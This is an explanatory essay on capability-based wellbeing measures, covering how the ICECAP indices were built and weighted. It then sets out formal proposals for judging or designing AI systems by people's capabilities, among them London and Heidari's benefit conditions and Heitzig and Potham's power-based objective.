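The version for older people came first. *Valuing the ICECAP capability index for older people*, by Coast, Flynn and colleagues, describes how it grew out of interviews about what makes life good. Interviewees first talked about their health, money, families and surroundings. When asked why these mattered, they gave answers that came down to five things: attachment, security, a role in life, enjoyment and control. The researchers had not planned to measure capability, but they turned to Sen's work because interviewees cared about poor health mainly for what it stopped them doing.

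Finding words for the five attributes took another 19 interviews. One man associated "vulnerable" with going out after dark, and another associated "security" with world conflict. The team eventually chose to describe security as being able to think about the future "without concern".

For the adult version, researchers interviewed 36 people to find the attributes and 18 more to settle the wording, according to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*. The five attributes are stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each has four levels, which always describe what the person can do or have. For autonomy, people choose between being able to be completely independent, independent in many things, independent in a few things, and not independent at all.

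The list deliberately leaves out health. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* explains that the attributes should capture what people value, separately from the things that make it possible, such as health and income. The list also leaves out politics, so a man who lost the right to vote would keep the same score unless he also felt less independent or less secure.

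### How choices became weights

Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, obtained the adult weights by best-worst scaling. Interviewers visited randomly chosen addresses in Britain, and 413 people completed the task. Each person saw 16 imaginary lives, each described by one level of every attribute, and picked the best and worst thing about each life. One life might combine complete independence and progress in everything with only a little love and friendship.

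Five attributes with four levels each make 1,024 possible lives, far too many to show one person. The researchers chose 16 in which the attributes varied independently, and showed half the respondents a mirror-image set.

They then fitted a model in which each of the 20 levels has a value, v. The chance that someone picks a level as the best of the five shown is e^v divided by the sum of e^v for all five. If one level's value is 1 higher than another's, people will pick it as best about 2.7 times as often. For the worst choices, the model uses −v instead of v, so the level with the lowest value is the most likely to be picked. The model also allows for some people choosing less consistently than others, which could otherwise look like a difference in what they care about.

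The model's values have no natural zero, so the researchers rescaled them. The top level of stability had a value of about 0.92, and the five bottom levels averaged about −0.98. The total values of a life with everything at the top level and one with everything at the bottom differed by 8.56. The weight for full stability is therefore (0.92 + 0.98) ÷ 8.56, or 0.222. The same calculation gives the other 19 weights.

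| Attribute | What the person is able to do or have | Level 4 (full) | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Feel settled and secure | 0.222 | 0.192 | 0.101 | −0.001 |
| Attachment | Love, friendship and support | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.024 |
| Autonomy | Be independent | 0.188 | 0.156 | 0.084 | 0.006 |
| Achievement | Achieve and progress | 0.181 | 0.159 | 0.091 | 0.021 |
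| Enjoyment | Enjoyment and pleasure | 0.181 | 0.154 | 0.069 | −0.003 |

A person's score is the sum of five weights, one from each row. Full capability in everything scores 1 and no capability in anything scores 0. A few bottom levels have negative weights only because they are worse than the average bottom level, but no total can fall below 0.

In every row, the step from level 4 to level 3 is the smallest. The weights for older people, based on 255 people aged 65 and over, break this pattern for security, where the largest step is between a little concern about the future and none.

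On the QALY scale, 0 means a state as bad as being dead. Coast and colleagues rejected that anchor because respondents would have to value death with little idea of what it involves. They also wanted to avoid using preferences to value death, in keeping with Sen's views. They gave 0 to the absence of capability and assumed that the dead have none. Flynn and colleagues add that a living person with no capability is not necessarily in a state equivalent to death. But if researchers multiply scores by time to get years of full capability, a year lived at the bottom of the scale counts as 0, the same as a year of being dead.

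### Two people and one cut

Suppose a council stops paying for care at home. Colin lives alone and needs help to wash and dress. Ruth is well, but she will have to look after her mother when the carers stop coming.

| Attribute | Ruth now | Ruth after the cut | Colin now | Colin after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Attachment | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
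| Achievement | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Enjoyment | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 0.978 | 0.888 | 0.619 | 0.542 |

Colin is much worse off than Ruth before and after the cut, but Ruth loses slightly more, 0.090 against 0.077. A health questionnaire would probably show no loss for her, since she isn't ill.

Ruth drops three levels and Colin one, so her loss would be three times his if all levels counted equally. The weights bring the two losses close together because people value the step from a little independence to none 2.4 times as highly as the step from complete independence to independence in many things. Ruth's loss would fall to 0.063, below Colin's, if she went on enjoying life as much as before.

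In a clinical trial, researchers can estimate these changes by giving the questionnaire to people with and without the treatment. A council deciding about Ruth and Colin has no comparison group, so it has to forecast their answers.

### Counting only shortfalls

Adding up gains and losses in this way assumes the aim is to maximize total capability. *Should the capability approach be applied in health economics?* questions that aim and suggests considering others, such as a "decent minimum" for everyone. Mitchell, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *Applying the Capability Approach in Health Economic Evaluations*, turn this idea into a method called sufficient capability. They borrow from Alkire and Foster's poverty measures, setting a level that counts as enough and aiming to raise people below it to that level.

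If the council decides that level 3 is enough in every attribute, a simple way to apply the method is to treat every 4 as a 3 and divide each score by 0.849, the score of someone at level 3 throughout. Ruth then scores 1 before and after the cut, so her loss is 0. Colin's score falls from 0.729 to 0.638, a loss of 0.091.

Unlike the MPI, this version records how far people are below the cutoff, and a small loss can't have an outsized effect. If Ruth later fell from level 3 to level 2 in autonomy, the measure would count only that one-level drop.

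The method counts the losses of carers in Ruth's position as zero, so, like leximin, it would favour one person like Colin over a thousand of them. The public's weights already give more importance to losses near the bottom of the scale, and the council would need a separate argument for ignoring losses near the top altogether.

### Whether people answer about what they can do

An ICECAP score measures capability only if respondents think about what they could do. Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013), in *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, asked 34 people in Britain to think aloud as they filled in the adult questionnaire. The participants also filled in the EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire that researchers use to calculate QALYs.

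Many understood the idea. One woman reported full attachment and later explained that she was "picky and choosy" about company. A man said he could be completely independent because he knew how to cook and iron, but he would hate to have to be. Like Sen's person who fasts, both had chosen to do less than they could.

Others were confused by "can", particularly in the question about attachment. One man wondered if it meant that he was worthy of love, then answered by saying how much he had. People also differed in which limits they took into account, with some thinking about their present circumstances and others about their potential. Four raters found an error or a struggle in 16 of the 170 answers, compared with 15 of 204 on the health questionnaire.

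The interviews showed little sign that people had lowered their expectations about capability, although older people reinterpreted "achievement" to mean health, hobbies and family. On the health questionnaire, by contrast, a 77-year-old who had to sit down every half hour reported no trouble with mobility. But few of the 34 interviewees were in poor health. Sen's worry may apply more to the older people's version, which asks whether people can have all the love and friendship they want. Someone who has learned to want little can truthfully give the top answer.

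In a larger test, Al‐Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, asked relatives of people who had had meningitis both what they were able to do and what they actually did. The 943 respondents gave the same level for both in 86 per cent of cases, a higher level for what they were able to do in 12 per cent, and a higher level for what they did in 2 per cent. About a third reported doing less than they were able to in at least one area, most often achievement. Putting the two questions side by side may have encouraged people to give different answers.

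For most people, then, a survey of functionings would have produced nearly the same results. Where people's capability and functioning differed, choice may not have been the reason. People in poor health were more likely to report a gap than people in full health, in all five areas. Al‐Janabi suggests that some of them remember what they used to do, or expect to do more in future, and so see their capability as separate from their present condition. If so, ICECAP would understate the capability people lose through illness. Colin might still report that he was able to be independent in a few things after his carers stopped coming, and the score would not show his loss.

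The survey also found that capability varied more with education, and functioning more with health. A government might therefore see a stronger case for schools if it measured capability, and for hospitals if it measured functioning. Al‐Janabi is cautious about this, because a survey taken at one time can't show what happens when somebody's health improves.

### Health, happiness and freedom

*An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* (Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues, 2012) compared the answers of 418 British adults with their circumstances. The researchers had expected 55 links between capability and factors such as income, work and relationships. They found 34 of these, and no link clearly ran in the opposite direction. They also found 33 of 42 expected links with health. Capability showed no link with neighbourhood deprivation.

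Happier people reported more capability in all five areas, so the score overlaps with happiness, the kind of measure Sen rejected. To see if it captured anything else, the survey included questions about whether life was full of opportunities, whether events were out of people's control, and whether they could do what they wanted. As one would hope, ICECAP scores matched these answers more closely than measures of health and happiness did, but only slightly.

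The answers are also fairly stable. In *Test–retest reliability of capability measurement in the UK general population* (Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues, 2014), people who answered twice, two weeks apart, were moderately consistent, though less so than on a health questionnaire. ICECAP's developers were involved in all these tests.

### Which health bodies use it

Official bodies have accepted capability measures mostly for care services. Mitchell and colleagues report that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, recommended them for evaluating social care in its 2014 manual. NICE kept the QALY as its standard measure for health. The review *ICECAP-O, the current state of play* reports that the Zorginstituut, a national health care body in the Netherlands, recommends ICECAP alongside the EQ-5D for long-term care.

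Using two measures creates a problem when they disagree. *Capability instruments in economic evaluations of health-related interventions* found ten evaluations that had used a capability questionnaire, all as a secondary measure. In one, on diabetic foot ulcers, the change in QALYs was negative and the change in capability was positive. In another, on declining health in older people, QALYs rose and capability fell. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2016 that researchers had made less progress on how bodies like NICE should use capability scores than on the questionnaires.

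### Whose weights

Flynn and colleagues advise other countries to estimate their own weights, but these aren't always available. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*, a study in China, used the British weights because no Chinese set existed. The Chinese questionnaire replaces love and friendship with "kindness", so the study applied a British weight for love to answers about kindness. For the older people's version, *Quality of life in older adults following a hip fracture* mentions a second set of weights, from 2,456 Australian adults. The British weights came only from people over 65, so any difference between the two sets could be due to age as well as nationality.

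People in the same country also disagree. Flynn and colleagues found two groups among their 413 respondents. One group of 216 people cared most about attachment, while the other 197 cared most about stability, with autonomy close behind. The published weights are an average of the two groups.

Suppose a woman moves into sheltered housing, where she has more company and less independence. Her attachment rises from 3 to 4 and her autonomy falls from 4 to 3. With the published weights, her score rises by 0.007. It would rise by 0.028 with the weights of the group that cared most about attachment, but fall by 0.014 with those of the other group. If she shares the second group's priorities, an official using the published weights will record an improvement even though she thinks her life has got worse. Any set of common weights can produce this mismatch, for the reasons given in the proof by Fleurbaey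 and others.

Coast and colleagues acknowledge that Sen rejected choices and desires as ways to value capabilities. They follow the health economist Richard Cookson in treating the answers as value judgements that inform a public decision about the weights but don't settle it. They planned further debate about the weights, possibly with charities and decision makers as well as older people. They also argue that best-worst scaling elicits something closer to values than to preferences, because nobody has to trade one thing for another. This argument is less convincing, since Flynn and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, call their own results preferences.

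Mitchell and colleagues give another reason for using the public's values: taxpayers fund the treatment and so have a stake in what it achieves. Personal weights are also hard to interpret. Lonelier respondents gave attachment less weight than others did. They may have learned to do without company, or people who care less about company may end up with less of it, and the survey results don't show which explanation is right.

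These replies make a reasonable case for average weights when a council divides a budget among thousands of strangers, especially since each person still reports their own levels. They are much weaker when the decision is about one known person, because someone can ask the woman whether she would rather have the company or the independence.

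## London and Heidari's model of when an AI system benefits a person

In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023; published in *Minds and Machines* in 2024), Alex John London and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University start from one person's own goals instead of the public's average weights. They ask whether an AI system leaves the person it deals with better able to live a life they have reason to want. They noticed that about half of the guidelines for responsible AI never mention benefit. Other writers had applied the capability approach to AI in prose, and London and Heidari wrote the ideas out as formal definitions. They want engineers and ethicists to share a vocabulary, and they advise against turning the definitions into software that checks compliance automatically.

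### From resources to a life plan

The model describes one competent adult at the time they deal with the system.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The person's resources, including information |
| c | Personal characteristics, such as strong legs or being able to read |
| s | Social conditions, such as roads, libraries and customs |
| f | One way of using the resources |
| b = f(x; s, c) | The functionings that result, which make up one possible life |
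| Q | The person's freedom: every life b they could reach |
| r(b) and θ | How much of each basic capability a life gives, and the minimum for each |
| Q* | Real freedom: the lives in Q that reach every minimum |
| v(b) | How well a life serves each of the person's own goals |
| M | The lives in Q that no other life in Q beats on v |

Q is the capability set, and c and s are conversion factors. Sen gave each life a single value, but London and Heidari's function v gives it a separate score for each goal, because some people deny that everything in a life can be measured on one scale. One life is better than another if it scores at least as high for every goal and higher for at least one. The scores in v reflect a person's considered values. A separate function, u, covers passing preferences, such as a drunk man's wish to email his former wife.

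London and Heidari use Nussbaum's list for the basic capabilities. Unlike her, they set the same minimum for every society but let it vary with a person's characteristics, since some people could never reach certain levels.

Suppose Edith, who is 82, is starting to forget what she needs to buy. She can choose among three lives. Her own goals are to entertain friends and keep her privacy. The minimum is 5 for both health and social ties.

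| Life | Health | Social ties | Entertaining | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks at home and has friends to dinner | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Lives on delivered meals and sees few people | 6 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Moves in with her son | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Her real freedom, Q*, contains the first and third lives, because the second falls below the minimum for social ties. Her best lives, M, are the first and second, because moving in with her son serves both her goals less well than cooking at home. London and Heidari allow for people who prefer a life below some minimum, as Edith might if she came to care most about privacy. They think society should make sure she has an alternative but generally not force her to take it.

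### Two conditions and two kinds of benefit

An "interaction" is anything another person or an AI system does that changes someone's resources, characteristics or social conditions. London and Heidari give two conditions that every permissible interaction must meet:

1. If Q* contained at least one life before the interaction, it must still contain one afterwards.
2. For every life b in M, the person must afterwards be able to reach some life that scores at least as high as b on every one of their goals.

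Suppose Edith's son installs a camera that reports to him, and she can't switch it off. Help would reach her faster after a fall, so her health score at home rises to 9, but her privacy score there drops from 8 to 3. The first condition holds, since she can still cook at home or move in with him. The second fails, because she no longer has an option that scores 6 for entertaining and 8 for privacy. If she could switch the camera off whenever she liked, all her original options would remain and both conditions would hold.

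A system can meet both conditions without doing any good. London and Heidari count something as a weak benefit if it improves a person's options only by the standard of passing preferences. Their example is a speaker that plays music on a spoken command, which is convenient but for many people does nothing for their plans. A meaningful benefit must do at least one of two things:

- It improves the person's real freedom, as measured by r.
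- It leaves every life in M matched or bettered on the person's own goals, and betters at least one.

A program that plans Edith's meals and tracks her groceries might let her give more dinners, raising her score for entertaining from 6 to 8 while her privacy score stays at 8. This is a meaningful benefit because it improves a life she already had reason to choose.

London and Heidari say that the most significant benefits lift someone above a minimum they could not reach before. Their formula for improving real freedom leaves out these cases, because it requires a new life that is better than some life already in Q*, and a person who could not reach every minimum had no lives in Q*. The definition should also count any change that gives such a person a first life in Q*. London and Heidari acknowledge a similar gap in the first condition. For people who start with no lives in Q*, they add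 a minimal duty not to reduce those people's access to basic capabilities any further.

The second condition is very strict because each goal has its own score, and a gain in one can't make up for a loss in another. If the council rearranged Edith's services so that her score for entertaining rose from 6 to 10 and her privacy score fell from 8 to 7, the change would fail, even if she would gladly have accepted it. The condition is reasonable in dealings between two people, because it amounts to a duty to ask, and Edith can accept an offer or keep what she has. It is much harder to apply to public decisions, which nearly always leave somebody with less of something they value.

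The condition also applies when a company withdraws a product. Once the meal planner is part of Edith's best life, taking it away lowers her from 8 back to 6 for entertaining and breaks the condition, even though she managed without the planner before. London and Heidari are right to stress that relying on a system makes a person vulnerable to its faults, but their condition would forbid a company from discontinuing a useful product unless its users had something as good.

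### The same gain, obtained in different ways

Suppose Edith feels safer with the camera and gets used to the loss of privacy, so her utility rises by the same amount in each of these cases. A measure of utility gain would give them all the same value.

| What happens | London and Heidari's term |
|---|---|
| Her son installs the camera for her safety without asking what she values | Unjustified paternalism |
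| He threatens to stop paying her carer unless she accepts it | Coercion |
| He tells her it is a smoke alarm | Deception |
| The manufacturer profits from her footage and gives her no fair return | Exploitation |
| He uses it to control whom she sees, whatever she wants | Domination |

London and Heidari treat domination as the general category that includes paternalism and exploitation. They describe coercion and deception as common ways of dominating someone.

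London and Heidari think paternalism can be justified, but only rarely, because anyone guessing at another person's values is likely to be wrong. In their example, a man who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and his friend pulls him off. This is acceptable because the friend knows what the man wants, the man is missing a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to explain, and the means are proportionate. Injuring him to keep him off the train would have been disproportionate. Edith's son does not meet these conditions because he could have talked to her. If Edith, worried about swindlers, installed a program that cuts off scam calls, it could justifiably override her later choices because she had agreed to it earlier.

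The formulas distinguish these wrongs less fully than the definitions in words do. Most of the wrongs in the table would break the second condition, so that condition alone isn't enough to distinguish them. They differ in the son's or the manufacturer's aims and methods, which the notation has no symbols for. An investigator would have to establish those from other evidence.

Exploitation fits the formulas least well, because someone may freely accept an unfair offer that adds to their options. London and Heidari reply that being treated as an equal is part of the basic capability for affiliation, so unfair treatment violates the first condition. But it violates that condition only if it leaves no life above the minimums, and an offer that Edith can refuse seems not to change the lives she could already choose.

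### Comparing one person's loss with another's

London and Heidari leave open whose interests should come first when a system affects several people. They suggest extending the model to a product's users by using their common or average life plans, and warn that such a product might mainly help people who are already privileged. An average plan would also have the same defect as ICECAP's average weights.

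The two conditions give a rough ranking of losses. Suppose a cut to a service leaves Edith's neighbour with no life above the minimum for health, while Edith loses only her dinners. His loss breaks the first condition, and London and Heidari call breaking it a serious moral wrong. Hers breaks only the second. Putting him first would follow Nussbaum's priority for claims below a threshold, and Stein's objection would apply too. If both of them stayed above every minimum and each lost a favourite life, the model would give no way to compare the losses.

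Extending the model to such cases requires a scale. Comparing people by r, with common weights for the basic capabilities, would ignore the goals that the second condition protects. One could compare them by v, but a score of 6 on Edith's goal of entertaining has no fixed relation to a score of 6 on her neighbour's goal of going fishing. Using r to compare people and v within each person's life risks the circle that Fleurbaey and others found. London and Heidari avoid that circle only because they never compare two people, so their model is better suited to judging whether a decision wrongs somebody than to deciding how much weight each person's loss should get.

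### Equal shares of what?

Much of the research on fairness in machine learning does compare people, usually by what a system gives them. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) argues that this repeats the mistake Sen found in Rawls. A fairness rule might give disabled job applicants a larger share of the online tests that employers use to choose candidates, but a blind applicant gains little from a test that doesn't work with the software that reads her screen aloud. In Edith's case, the equivalent would be giving every pensioner the same meal planner without checking who could use it.

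Lundgard's other case is a program that suggests the next word in a text message. Researchers treated its accuracy as a resource and used Rawls's difference principle to give more of it to speakers of African-American English. They did not find out whether those speakers wanted it. Some might welcome the help, while others might find the suggestions insulting. The researchers had anonymous online workers test the program and asked them to judge it as if they spoke the dialect. Lundgard concedes that the researchers applied only part of Rawls's theory, in a setting Rawls never intended, so the case counts against accuracy as a measure of benefit more than against Rawls.

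Lundgard wants a measure of justice to be sensitive to differences between people, and public so that anyone can check it. Resource measures are easy to check, but capability measures may need a lot of private information. London and Heidari's model has both features, but in different parts. A public body could announce the minimums in θ and check whether people reach them. The goals in v are much harder for an outsider to verify, and collecting them for everyone affected would invade the privacy that people like Edith value.

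### Who chooses the capabilities

The model requires a list of basic capabilities as well as a close understanding of the person. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) object to taking the list from Nussbaum and want the communities a system will affect to choose it. They also reject adding up utility, because a large gain for the majority can hide serious harm to a minority. For example, predictive policing might reduce armed robbery but leave some residents less free if officers already treat them more harshly than others.

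Bondi and colleagues propose that researchers start by asking people what they want to be able to do, and which of these things matter most to the most vulnerable. Members of every affected group take part throughout, receive some form of compensation, and can end the project. They advise against settling disagreements by a simple vote, because a majority might choose to build a polluting factory beside the homes of a minority. They prefer moderated discussion aimed at decisions everyone can reasonably accept.

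This is close to Sen's view, and it answers the objection that a distant expert has imposed the list. It doesn't guarantee agreement, and Bondi and colleagues admit that assembling suitable panels is still difficult. A community's list also can't replace Edith's own goals. Even if her neighbours ranked safety above privacy, that would not entitle them to put a camera in her kitchen.

### Checking the conversion factors

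A developer with thousands of users can't interview each one, as London and Heidari's model seems to require. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) offer a more practical check, which is to ask what conversion factors a system's designers have assumed its users have.

Their main evidence is a 2019 study of a widely used American program that predicted which patients were at risk. The program scored Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients because it used health care spending to measure illness. Spending reflects illness only among people who can get care, and the designers had in effect assumed that everyone could.

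Ratti and Graves propose a four-step audit. Developers document how they built the system. Software then flags passages in the documents that relate to conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages, then meet the developers to change the design. In an invented example, a program chooses which diabetic patients will receive healthy meals at home. The auditors would ask whether it assumes that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which homeless patients may lack. They would also ask whether the developers left out poorly scanned medical records, which may come from underserved areas.

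The audit could find groups that a system fails, and changing the design might help them without anyone ranking their losses. It concentrates on one capability, health, and gives no formula for benefit. Ratti and Graves present it as a proposal, not a tested method. They describe London and Heidari's aim as formalising ethical concerns, and their own as giving developers practical guidance.

Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, separates judging a system's goals by society's values from building those values into its data and training. London and Heidari's conditions belong mainly to the first task, while the audit connects the two. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) goes further in applying the capability approach to design. Without assuming which goals people have, it measures each person's power to reach a wide range of goals and combines the results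 across people into an objective for an AI system to pursue.

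## Heitzig and Potham's objective: counting the goals each person can reach

London and Heidari's model depends on knowing what Edith values. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham try to do without this knowledge. They want AI systems to protect and increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of goals, whichever goals they have. In August 2025, they set out a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. A year later, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they derived most of the formulas from explicit axioms.

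Heitzig and Potham leave out people's actual goals because goals change and nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour. This also distinguishes their proposal from "assistance games", in which an AI system tries to learn a person's utility function by interacting with them. They criticise London and Heidari's model because an AI system would need a deep understanding of what things mean to people to apply it, and because the list of basic capabilities is difficult to compile. Their own system needs a model of how the world works and a model of how people would act if they had a given goal. That is still a lot to require, but the system doesn't need to know what Edith wants.

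### One person's power

A goal, in this theory, is a condition of the world that either holds or does not, such as "Asha is at her sister's house". The symbol C stands for a person's capability to attain one goal:

- If the goal already holds, C is 1.
- If it does not hold yet, C is γ times the average value that C will have one step later, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.
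- If everything ends without the goal being reached, C is 0.

C is therefore the chance of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. If γ is 0.9, a goal that Asha is sure to reach in two steps has a C of 0.81. A goal with a 50% chance of success at the next step and no chance afterwards has a C of 0.45.

The axioms only partly determine this formula. Heitzig and Potham require C to depend only on the probabilities of what will happen, and to be 0 only if the goal is out of reach. They also require that an outcome common to two situations not affect which ranks higher. The theorem behind expected-utility theory then implies that C is an average over the possible next states, but the average could be of C itself or of some rescaled version of it. They chose the simplest version, which they described as a pragmatic choice.

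The probabilities depend on how Asha would act if she had the goal, whether or not she actually has it. Conversion factors therefore enter through the two models. If Asha uses a wheelchair and the bus has no ramp, C for her sister's house is low. Sen's contented man in a wheelchair would keep his claim to help, because his contentment does not improve his chance of reaching places with steps. The behaviour model also includes people's mistakes and habits, so someone who would get lost on the way has less power than someone who would not.

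The next step combines the C values for all the goals a person might have into that person's power, I. Here the axioms do most of the work:

1. Every goal counts alike, and adding a goal that Asha can't reach changes nothing. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it does not affect which of them gives her more power. These conditions, with continuity, mean that I must depend on a sum over goals of some function of C.
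2. A person has more power with reliable options. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase I, so the function has to curve upwards.
3. If delay reduces every C by the same proportion, the ranking of situations must stay the same. The function must then be a power of C, written C^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.
4. If two parts of a person's life do not affect each other, the power from each must add up. Suppose Asha can choose any of four places to go and, separately, either of two meals. She has eight combinations, and her power should be the sum of what each choice gives her. Only a logarithm does this.

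The result is I = log₂(Σ C^ζ), where the sum is over all possible goals. I is measured in bits, so a person has 1 bit if they can choose between two goals and be certain of reaching either, and 2 bits if they can choose among four such goals.

Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. If a person can bring about whichever they like, I is 2 bits. If one outcome will happen regardless of what they do, I is 0. If all four are equally likely whatever they do, each C is ¼, the sum of the squares is also ¼, and I is −2 bits. Heitzig and Potham like this symmetry between full control and pure chance. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which lets the person reach any of four outcomes with probability ½, gives 0.

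### Combining people

The system then combines everyone's power at a given moment into one number, P. Heitzig and Potham require that P rise when anyone gains power and that it not depend on who has which level of power. People whose power is the same in two situations must not affect how P ranks those situations. Heitzig and Potham also require that adding an "all powerful" person leave P unchanged, because they care about disempowerment. These conditions again lead to a sum, this time over people.

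Delay that reduces everyone's C by the same proportion takes the same number of bits from each person, and it must not change the ranking. Only three kinds of function then remain. One simply adds up everyone's bits, another gives extra weight to people who already have many, and the third gives extra weight to people who have few. An axiom of inequality aversion, under which moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, leaves only the third. So does an axiom that some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to an equally powerful person. A last axiom, like step 4 above, brings in the logarithm:

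P = −log₂(Σ 2^(−ξI)), adding up over people.

The parameter ξ sets how much priority the measure gives to people with the least power. With ξ = 1, no discounting, and goals that people can reach with certainty, each person contributes 1 divided by the number of goals they can reach. P falls as the sum of these contributions rises.

Suppose Asha can get to the clinic, the shops, her sister's house and the library, and Ben can get only to the clinic and the shops.

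| Situation | Asha's goals | Ben's goals | Total of contributions | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 | 2 | 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75 | 0.415 |
| Asha loses her sister's house and the library | 2 | 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 0 |
| Ben loses the shops | 4 | 1 | 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 | −0.32 |

Under the formula, Ben's loss is worse than Asha's, although he loses one goal and she loses two. Each loses exactly one bit, so a sum of bits would treat the two changes as equal. By a count of goals, taking the shops from Ben would be the smaller loss. Unlike London and Heidari's conditions, the formula can therefore compare one person's loss with another's.

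The trade-offs are milder when people have many options. Heitzig and Potham worked out that if someone with many options, such as 20, loses one, two more options for another person with the same number would make up for it, as would five more for someone with twice as many.

#### Protecting a last choice

Ben's case shows the system's strongest protection, which *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* states as a corollary. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, then no gain, however large, to k other people who start with 1 bit of power each can outweigh reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0.

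Heitzig and Potham (2025) set ξ = 1, which makes k = 1. Suppose three people can each reach two goals, so the reciprocals of their goal counts sum to 1.5. If one person loses a goal and the other two can now reach five each, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so P rises and the system would prefer the change. One neighbour's gains can never outweigh a person's loss of their last choice, but two neighbours' gains can.

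A higher ξ gives more protection. Protecting one person's last choice against the gains of a thousand others requires a ξ of about 10, and protecting it against the gains of eight billion others requires about 33. At such high values, though, the measure starts to behave like leximin, the rule that gives priority to the worst-off person. With ξ = 1, raising one person from two goals to three is worth as much as preventing two people from falling from four goals to three. With ξ = 10, it is worth as much as preventing 60 such falls.

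Heitzig and Potham concede that this degree of inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. The corollary only partly supports that defence, because a number the designer picks determines how many people's gains it takes to override the "right". Nussbaum's thresholds, by contrast, do not weaken as the number of other people grows.

The total also depends on the number of people, since everyone whose power is finite adds to it. If a third person who can reach four goals joins Asha and Ben, the total rises from 0.75 to 1 and P falls to 0, the same as if Asha had lost half her goals. A birth would therefore reduce aggregate power even if the child had as many options as the best-off person. Heitzig and Potham mention that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large contexts. The difficulty does not affect decisions that leave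 the number of people unchanged.

#### Combining moments

The full objective adds up power over the future and across uncertain outcomes, with further parameters for how much to discount later power and how much to avoid risk and inequality over time. Suppose two people are compared over two periods. In the steady case, one person has 1 bit and the other has 2 bits in both periods. In the other case, both have 1 bit in the first period and 2 bits in the second. With ξ = 1, the contributions are 0.75 in each period of the steady case, and 1 and then 0.5 in the other. The sums are equal, but if the inequality parameter for time is 2, the formula squares each period's contribution before adding, which gives 1.125 for the steady case and 1.25 for the other. The objective ranks the lower total higher, so it favors the steady case.

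Heitzig and Potham combine power across people at each moment, then across time. A student and a pensioner therefore count as unequal today even if their whole lives turn out the same. An appendix gives a version that calculates each person's lifetime power first, but the reasons for combining people first are mostly practical.

### How it differs from Klyubin's "empowerment"

Other researchers had already proposed that AI systems should empower people, using a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005. Their "empowerment" is the largest amount of information that a person's choice of action could carry about what happens next. Someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes with certainty has 3 bits of empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's I is also 3 bits in this case, and they prove that in a simple one-step setting, with ζ = 1 and a person who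 never makes mistakes, I is at least as large as empowerment.

The measures differ when people make mistakes, because Klyubin's depends on what a person's actions could achieve, while the measure I depends on what the person would probably achieve. For example, a person choosing from a menu might be nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | I (bits) | Klyubin's measure (bits) |
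|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.70 | 1 |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 | 3 |
| 100 | 8% | −0.53 | 6.6 |

A system that maximised Klyubin's measure would offer this person as many options as possible, whereas one that maximised I would stop at eight, because offering more than eight would make them less likely to get what they want.

The same reasoning leads the system to check instructions. Suppose a person presses the wrong button one time in ten, γ is 0.99, and each request for confirmation takes one more step. If the system obeys at once, C is 0.89 for whichever goal the person has. If it asks for confirmation once, C rises to 0.964, but if it asks twice, the extra delay lowers C to 0.958, so the system asks once and then obeys. It also has a reason to commit in advance to what each button will do, since people can plan better when they know how it will respond.

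### What counts as one goal

The measure has no explicit weights, since every goal on the list counts the same. But whoever draws up the list weights it implicitly, because a part of life listed as many goals counts for more than one listed as a single goal.

Suppose the designer lists going to the clinic on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday as four separate goals. Asha can now reach seven goals and Ben five, although nothing in their lives has changed. If Ben can no longer reach the shops, the contributions add up to 1/7 + 1/4, or 0.393. If Asha can no longer reach her sister's house and the library, they add up to 1/5 + 1/5, or 0.4, so her loss now counts as worse than his. Without the shops, Ben can go only to the clinic, but he gets credit for 2 bits of power because he can choose which of the four days to go.

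A similar problem arose with the MPI, where a deprivation's weight depends on how many other indicators share its dimension. But the MPI's ten weights are published in a table that anyone can dispute, while a list of possible goals might run to millions of entries that nobody reads. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have.

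They acknowledge in an appendix that some goals come in many more variations than others and that someone could manipulate the list. To fix this, they drop the separate list and treat every possible state of the world model as a goal. The count then depends on how detailed the model is, because a model that records the day of the clinic visit has more states than one that does not. In 2025 they had advised against treating single end states as goals, partly because the resulting set "would not behave well under world model refinements".

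#### The older dispute over counting options

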